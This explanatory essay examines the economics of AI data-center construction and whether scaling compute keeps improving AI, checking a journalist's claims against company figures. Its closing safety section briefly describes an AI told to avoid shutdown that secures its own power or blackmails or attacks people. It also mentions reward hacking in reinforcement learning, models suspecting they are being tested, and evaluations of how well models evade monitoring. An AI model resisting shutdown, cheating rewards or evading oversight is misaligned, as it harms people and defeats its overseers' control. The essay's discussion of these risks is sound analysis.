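A profitable company can usually fix this by building less, but that gets harder once it has signed contracts. By Bloomberg's count, reported in *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion* (Stanciuc, 2026), Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle have committed $1.3 trillion to future leases and $1.9 trillion to other orders. Alphabet alone has committed more than $1 trillion, nearly eight times as much as a year earlier.

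That total isn't directly comparable with the $740 billion, which is for a single year. Some of the leases run for thirty years, and some of the money is for other things, such as content and consumer devices. The total also leaves out existing leases and debt, according to IT之家's *AI基建掀起军备竞赛* (2026), a Chinese summary of the Bloomberg report.

CoreWeave, the former cryptocurrency miner whose hall Witt visited, has much less room for error. Global Data Center Hub (2026), in *CoreWeave's $2.1B in Customer Advances Topped Its Operating Cash Flow*, argues that the biggest companies pay for data centers from their own operations, while companies like CoreWeave need someone else's money. The first half of that is less true than it used to be. The second half is clear from the third-quarter results in Dina (2026), in *CoreWeave forecast rises as it rules out new unsecured debt for now*:

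| CoreWeave | Amount |
|---|---|
| Revenue, third quarter of 2026 | $3.66 billion |
| Operating income | $207 million |
| Interest costs | $846 million |
| Net loss | $709 million |
| Debt at the end of September | about $46.9 billion |
| Contracted future revenue | $132.5 billion |
| Capital spending planned for 2026 | $37–39 billion |

CoreWeave's revenue rose 168 percent from a year earlier, but its interest was four times its operating income. In 2026 it plans to spend about three times its expected revenue on new equipment and buildings. Its contracts are worth about ten times its expected 2026 revenue, so the business can work if the new sites open on time and the customers can pay. A long delay would leave it owing interest without the income from those sites.

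Like Blackstone, lenders seem to trust CoreWeave's customers more than CoreWeave itself. The company is arranging a loan tied to customer contracts, and early talks point to a yield of 7 to 7.5 percent, about half what its junk bonds pay. The finance chief, Nitin Agrawal, has ruled out further unsecured borrowing by the parent company through 2027 at current yields. Customers also advanced $2.1 billion in the third quarter, more than CoreWeave's operations brought in, and the company expects about $9 billion more in prepayments and deposits over the following three months.

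CoreWeave has few such customers. Microsoft provided 62 percent of its revenue in 2024, according to CoreWeave's IPO prospectus, though large contracts with OpenAI and Meta have since spread the risk a little. Nvidia is even harder to replace, because it sells CoreWeave its chips, owns some of its shares, and agreed in September 2025 to buy computing capacity that CoreWeave cannot sell to others. That agreement would help if CoreWeave lost one customer, but it would help less in a general slump, when Nvidia's own sales would also be falling.

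### What an AI company earns

The rent and interest ultimately have to come from people who pay to use AI. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published detailed figures when it prepared to sell shares to the public. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) summarizes them. Revenue rose from $1.4 billion in the third quarter of 2025 to $11.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026 and $17 billion in the third. Quarterly growth slowed from about 144 percent to 47 percent.

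Anthropic reported a net loss of $23.3 billion, most of it an accounting charge recorded because its convertible notes, which holders can exchange for shares, had risen in value. Its operating loss, a better guide to the business, was $567 million. The company mainly blames the high price of computing power it rents on short contracts. It also recorded $2 billion in non-cash charges for matching employees' donations, without which it would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion.

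This is good evidence against the idea that nobody will pay for AI. Anthropic also told investors that short-term computing power "currently costs significantly more" than power under its long contracts, which gives some support to Witt's report of unmet demand. Short-term rentals often cost more, so the premium alone does not prove a shortage, but it would probably not last if many data centers were empty.

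Anthropic's commitments are a bigger concern than its losses. It has promised to spend $895.4 billion, mostly on computing and infrastructure, which is about thirteen years of revenue at the third-quarter rate. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026) adds that this total excludes another $150 billion to $175 billion in estimated computing payments. Anthropic had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September, so it is counting on several more years of rapid growth. If revenue stopped growing, the cloud companies and landlords expecting those payments would also be in trouble.

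Anthropic's figures also provide a small test of Witt's point about similar products. Its revenue grew by $5.4 billion between the second and third quarters, and would have grown by about $6 billion without price reductions and contractual discounts. So prices are falling, but usage has grown much faster. These results don't show whether Anthropic's weaker competitors are doing as well.

### Nvidia and retirement savings

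When Witt wrote his article, Nvidia made up about 8 percent of the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. He told TechStuff that this was the largest share for any stock since records began, and that Nvidia and Microsoft together made up about 15 percent of the market. Many Americans save for retirement through funds that track the index, so Witt argues in the article that they need Nvidia to succeed to retire comfortably.

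Nvidia's share price has fallen by almost 90 percent twice under Huang. Another fall that size would directly take about 7 percent off the S&P 500, given Nvidia's 8 percent weight in the index. That would be painful but no worse than many ordinary market declines. The larger danger is that other big technology stocks would fall at the same time. On October 30, 2026, concern about AI spending and a poor forecast from the chipmaker Intel helped push the S&P 500 down 1.8 percent. Companies in the Nasdaq 100, an index with more technology stocks, lost over $1 trillion in value. Aleksandar Tomic, an economist at Boston College, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that if the technology companies sneezed, the rest of the market "would catch pneumonia." He also warned that their borrowing could make credit more expensive for other businesses.

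If Nvidia falls, the effect on the rest of the industry will depend on the cause. Witt told TechStuff that the company faces three risks: competition, cheaper training methods, and a point at which more chips stop producing better AI. The third would hurt nearly everyone in the industry. Competition from Google's chips could cut Nvidia's profits but make new data centers cheaper to build. Companies that had just filled their data centers with chips at the old prices would still suffer, because competitors could offer the same computing for less.

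### Collapse or uneven losses

Ed Zitron, who writes the newsletter Where's Your Ed At, expects the boom to collapse. He argues that AI companies lose money serving their customers, that their revenue is far too small for the sums involved, and that much of the demand for new data centers comes from a few AI developers who depend on investors. Anthropic's results are strong evidence against the first claim, at least for Anthropic. The second claim is weaker than it was in 2025, when Anthropic's quarterly revenue was a twelfth of what it is now. The third is better supported, because so many of the contracts trace back to the same few companies.

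Briggs, the Goldman Sachs economist, thought in October 2025 that the spending was sustainable. He estimated that generative AI would bring American companies additional capital income with a present value of about $8 trillion. That is well above the $3.2 trillion in Bloomberg's count, although the two figures cover different companies and periods. Much of the income could also go to businesses that use AI but have never built a data center. Briggs cautioned that the companies that invest first in a new technology are often not the eventual winners.

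Lichtenberg compares Witt's views with those of Jamie Dimon, the head of JPMorgan, who expects AI to pay off overall, as cars and television did, while many of its investors do badly. The 2026 results fit Dimon's view better than Zitron's. The research firm Gartner has also warned that much of the spending may never pay off, which is compatible with Dimon's view. Companies like CoreWeave are the most exposed because they have to pay interest now on buildings that will earn money later. Microsoft, with almost $183 billion in cash from operations in its latest fiscal year, could afford to wait several years for customers.

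## Whether more chips keep producing better AI

Waiting several years for customers makes sense only if AI keeps improving. Witt says the construction boom is based on the premise that putting more Nvidia chips in a data center produces better AI. He told TechStuff that this had held for thirteen or fourteen years, since a graduate student trained an unusually good image-recognition program on Nvidia gaming cards. But nobody is entirely sure why it works, and Witt expects the gains to level off at some point. In the article, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, says that whether AI will hit a "brick wall" is an empirical question.

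### What a scaling law predicts

The premise comes from scaling laws, which are measured regularities in how a model's prediction error falls as training compute, data and model size grow. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations in a training run. Jared Kaplan and Sam McCandlish, both now at Anthropic, led the 2020 OpenAI study that made these laws well known. A simple version is:

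*L* = *E* + *k*/*C*ᵃ

Here *L* is the average error, *C* is training compute, and *E* is a floor that no model can get below, because text is partly unpredictable. Researchers estimate the constants *k* and *a* from smaller runs. Suppose that *a* is 0.15 and that a run of 10²³ operations leaves the error 0.40 above the floor:

| Training compute | Error above the floor | Improvement |
|---|---|---|
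| 10²³ | 0.40 | |
| 10²⁴ | 0.28 | 0.12 |
| 10²⁵ | 0.20 | 0.08 |
| 10²⁶ | 0.14 | 0.06 |

Going from 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ takes a hundred times as much extra computing as going from 10²³ to 10²⁴ and brings half the improvement. More chips always help in this formula, but buying them becomes less and less worthwhile unless small improvements in prediction are very valuable.

More chips may still be producing better AI. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), OpenAI's chief scientist published the prediction error of the company's models on private code held out of their training. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) puts the error at about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, and says models began resolving open mathematical problems once the error fell to about 0.76. If these are natural logarithms, the typical probability models gave the correct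 next token rose only from 37 to 47 percent. Eliezer Yudkowsky points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) that nobody had worked out in advance which abilities would appear at which error.

### Training, algorithms and thinking time

Training compute is only one source of progress. Better algorithms get more out of each operation. Moonshot, the Chinese developer of the Kimi models, found a way of connecting a model's layers that matched the standard design with 20 percent less training compute, equivalent to having 25 percent more chips. Developers can also use more compute at inference by letting a model write out long reasoning before it answers.

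Reinforcement learning teaches a model to use that extra reasoning well. It comes after pretraining, the stage in which the model learns to predict text, so its benefits do not appear in the pretraining error. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, replied to OpenAI with Anthropic's own figures. The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 reports many of them in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026):

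| Model | Pretraining error | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 176.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 0.237 | 179.4 |

The capability score is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one number. Each company measures error on its own code, so OpenAI's and Anthropic's errors are not comparable. The capability scores are not strictly comparable either, because Anthropic tested Claude in its best internal setup and OpenAI's models in their public one.

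OpenAI's o3 scores 22 points higher than GPT-4o, although their pretraining error is almost the same. It also scores higher than GPT-4.5, which is better at predicting text, so judging the two by pretraining alone would rank them in the wrong order.

### Ten trillion trillion operations

Witt's total for a training run, ten trillion trillion operations, is 10²⁵. A rough check multiplies the number of GPUs by their rated speed, the share of that speed they achieve, and the length of the run in seconds:

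20,000 × (2.5 × 10¹⁵) × 0.4 × (2.6 × 10⁶) ≈ 5 × 10²⁵

This describes 20,000 GPUs of the kind in Witt's GB300 rack, running for 30 days at 40 percent of their rated speed. They would reach 10²⁵ operations in about six days. In that time, their 278 racks would use about 5.4 million kilowatt-hours, as much as 520 American homes use in a year.

Witt's figure is about right for GPT-4, released in 2023, which Epoch AI put at roughly 2 × 10²⁵. It is much too low for the largest models since then, such as xAI's Grok 4 from 2025, which Epoch AI estimates at about 5 × 10²⁶.

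But many of the best models are smaller than that. Anthropic says most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, counting reinforcement learning. Vladimir Nesov, a commenter in *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), thinks the largest Claude models probably used more, and guesses about 1.5 × 10²⁷ for the next big one.

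A one-gigawatt site with half a million of these GPUs could in principle do 10²⁶ operations in a little over two days, and could reach Nesov's figure of 1.5 × 10²⁷ in five weeks. The final training runs therefore account for only a small part of the construction that Witt saw.

### Whether progress has leveled off

OpenAI did hit something like a plateau in pretraining. Mowshowitz notes that, except in the larger GPT-4.5, its models' pretraining error changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. Customers would hardly have noticed, because the models kept improving through reinforcement learning and longer reasoning. Epoch AI finds that the best score on its index grew almost twice as fast in the two years after April 2024 as in the two years before.

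Pretraining then began to improve again. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) calculate that OpenAI's error fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, then seven times as fast, by 0.156 a year. They work at METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models.

The commenter gw gives a less dramatic explanation for the acceleration in *gw's Shortform* (2026). OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and solving the problem let it apply two years of research at once and use chips it could not use before. If this is right, part of the acceleration is catching up and will not last.

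The philosopher Toby Ord has suggested that the sudden bend may be a measurement artifact, and OpenAI concedes that its test set is small. Anthropic's figures make that less likely, because they come from different code and show faster progress too. The error of Anthropic's leading models fell from 0.279 in June 2024 to 0.250 in April 2026, and then to 0.225 in an unreleased model in November 2026. The second decline was roughly three times as fast as the first, a much smaller acceleration than OpenAI's.

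Capability scores have not sped up as much as OpenAI's pretraining. One hypothesis from METR researchers is that models differ in how well they use additional output tokens, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). The blogger nostalgebraist argues in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread opened in 2024, that OpenAI and Anthropic each doubled their pace only once, which would mean that progress is fast but does not keep getting faster. By this account, OpenAI's doubling came in 2024 and Anthropic's in late 2025, perhaps both because of reinforcement learning for reasoning.

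AI models still appear to be improving. Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 154 on Epoch AI's index in the month Witt's article came out. By the time *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* (Lee) came out, the record was 166.

Test scores can overstate how useful a model is, though. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares benchmark estimates of how long a task AI can complete with what OpenAI and Google report from their own work. At an 80 percent success rate, the benchmark estimates are 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. This gap is a good reason to distrust forecasts that extend the benchmark curves, but it is not evidence that progress has stopped.

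### DeepSeek and cheaper training

Witt also saw cheaper training as a risk for Nvidia, and investors had already reacted to that risk. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model that anyone could download. DeepSeek had estimated that the final training run for R1's base model cost less than $6 million, and Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value in a day.

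The $6 million figure excluded earlier experiments and the purchase of the chips. R1 was also slightly behind the frontier. Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) finds that it matched the best models publicly available 130 days earlier. Interconnects' *Kimi K3* attributes R1's success to DeepSeek switching to reasoning models faster than many American companies.

Training methods have kept getting more efficient since then, but AI companies have still bought more computing. The clearest example is Anthropic, which says its best models need less training compute than outsiders assume. Josh You, in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, puts the company's spending on computing and infrastructure at $433 million in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone.

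Very little of that spending can have gone to final training runs. If renting a GPU costs $4 an hour, a run of 10²⁶ operations costs about $110 million at the speeds assumed above, roughly 1 percent of the quarter's spending. The rest pays for answering customers' queries and for research. Kaplan says compute may still be the most important resource in AI research, because developers need it for experiments, artificial training data and reinforcement learning.

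Witt was right that more efficient training methods were possible, but so far they have not reduced demand for chips. As each operation has achieved more, companies have found more uses for computing. Demand for chips could still fall if customers stopped wanting more AI, but efficient training would not be the cause.

### Running out of text

Scaling laws assume that data grows along with compute, but the supply of human writing is limited. In 2024, Pablo Villalobos and colleagues at Epoch AI estimated the stock of public human-written text at about 300 trillion tokens and forecast that developers would use all of it at some point between 2026 and 2032.

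That period has begun, and pretraining is improving faster than before. Developers have partly replaced human text with training data written by models, which works best where software can check the result, as in mathematics and programming. Reinforcement learning needs even less text, because the model learns from its own attempts. Anthropic runs thousands of separate practice environments for it, according to 机器之心. The published errors come from tests on code, so they might not reveal a shortage of good text about history or law.

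Some text is also legally off limits. In September 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit over books it had downloaded from pirate libraries, about $3,000 for each of roughly half a million titles. Witt was one of the claimants. The judge had ruled that Anthropic could lawfully train on books, and could buy and scan printed copies, but could not keep a pirated library. Anthropic therefore paid for how it got the books, not for training on them. The half a million books contain perhaps 60 billion tokens, only 0.02 percent of Epoch AI's estimated stock.

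### How much of the progress comes from chips

McCandlish credits algorithms with much of the recent improvement, and Kaplan thinks a developer might stay at the frontier without any single training run exceeding 10²⁶ operations. McCandlish also supports lowering the regulatory threshold from 10²⁶ to 10²⁵ operations, and expects this to affect their company, Anthropic, more than most of its competitors, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). This makes their account more credible, even though Anthropic has an interest in looking efficient.

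Independent evidence comes from models with downloadable weights, which outsiders can test. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* compares models that predict text equally well and finds that newer ones still score higher. Among models with the same pretraining error, capability rises 52 percent as fast as it does for the best open models overall, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 35 to 75 percent. About half of the progress in these models therefore comes from something other than pretraining. That progress still requires chips, since reinforcement learning and long reasoning both use a lot of compute.

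Having the most chips also may not be enough to produce the best AI. Amazon is one of the largest builders of data centers and has far more resources than Moonshot. Yet by Raschka's measure, Amazon's Ergo was 177 days behind the best public closed models on December 3, 2026, while Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind. Amazon may have given Ergo few of its chips, so this comparison is weak evidence about compute and better evidence about skill.

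Moonshot may also owe part of its position to other developers, because a model can be trained on a stronger model's answers. The lag also varies by subject. Barry reports in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that the best open model was six to seven months behind in cybersecurity. And the closed labs have better models they have not released.

The best evidence that chips matter would come from watching a good team that suddenly lost access to them. If Kaplan is right that research depends on compute for experiments, the team could still use the methods it already knew but would find new ones more slowly.

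This makes it hard to divide the credit between chips and algorithms. Epoch AI separates them statistically by comparing models' capabilities with the compute used to train them. That method counts a better algorithm as software progress even if researchers needed thousands of GPUs to discover it. Witt's premise is too simple for a single training run, but it describes a whole company better.

### Room for growth until 2030

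In 2024 Jaime Sevilla and colleagues at Epoch AI estimated that by 2030 power would limit a training run to about 2 × 10²⁹ operations, and the supply of chips would limit it to about 9 × 10²⁹. Most of the 2026 Claude models were trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, which is 1/2,000 of the lower limit.

It would also take a lot of electricity. The half-million-GPU site described above would need more than twelve years for such a run. Finishing it in six months with the same chips would take 25 gigawatts, a third of the average load that Berkeley Lab projects for all American data centers in 2030. More efficient chips would reduce the power needed, but the run would probably still have to be spread over several sites.

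Money is likely to run short sooner. Anthropic spends close to $40 billion a year on compute, and that amount has been quadrupling annually. Four more years at that pace would bring it to about $10 trillion, or almost a third of American GDP. Growth in compute has to slow well before that, and progress will then depend more on algorithms. McCandlish expects AI to do a growing share of the work of finding new ones, so progress could speed up even if training runs do not grow much.

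### Racing and risk

Witt says little in the article about what this pace means for safety. He had written about safety a month earlier in a New York Times essay, "The A.I. Prompt That Could End the World." The prompt, as he described it to TechStuff, tells an AI that can act in the real world to do anything it can to avoid being turned off. The AI might then secure its own power supply, or blackmail or attack people who tried to stop it.

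He also worries that AI could help someone make a lethal virus. Developers train models to refuse such requests, but the models keep the ability, and a version not yet trained this way might do whatever its user asked. Witt compares this danger to a laboratory leak.

Witt does not think the companies can slow down. Each wants to win what may be the greatest prize in the history of capitalism, and American lawmakers fear that regulation would let China take the lead. He told TechStuff that there was "functionally no regulation at all" and that "some kind of big accident" would probably have to happen before people recognized the danger.

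The remark about regulation was already an exaggeration. California had passed a law on frontier AI, SB 53, in September 2025, and New York followed with the RAISE Act. But both laws define a frontier model by a threshold of 10²⁶ operations, and most of the Claude models released in 2026 fall below it. McCandlish therefore wants regulators to consider what a model can do as well as how much compute went into it.

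The companies have also slowed down a little. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI wrote that the company paused training and evaluation of its top models in September 2026, which put it at a real competitive disadvantage. In November Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, announced that the company would delay pretraining its next frontier model by at least six weeks to work on security and alignment. Pachocki wants labs to adopt common limits on pretraining error and not to cross each one until they can monitor AI behavior well enough.

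Kaplan supports the aim but sees problems with the measure. A limit on pretraining would have stopped GPT-4.5 before it stopped the more capable o3. Developers could make the error look worse while losing almost nothing commercially. They would also rely more on reinforcement learning, where a badly designed reward can teach a model to cheat. In Anthropic's automated tests, models with stronger pretraining misbehaved less, with scores falling from 3.19 for Claude Haiku 5.5 to 2.67 for Fable 5.2. Kaplan calls this result preliminary, partly because Fable 5.2 was also the most likely to suspect it was being tested.

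Ivanov's estimate implies that a limit on pretraining could at most halve the speed of progress, if his results for open models also hold for closed ones. Kaplan would also measure finished models' abilities, how well they can evade monitoring, and how much AI research is done by AI. He wants independent evaluators inside the companies, which Anthropic and OpenAI have both promised.

These steps are only weak evidence against Witt's claim that nobody can slow down. They are voluntary, and The Rupture Brief notes that Altman and Brockman's essay names no outside body to verify compliance. The competition Witt describes also continues. Kimi K3.1 Pro is 93 days behind the best public models, so a six-week delay could use up almost half of the American companies' lead.
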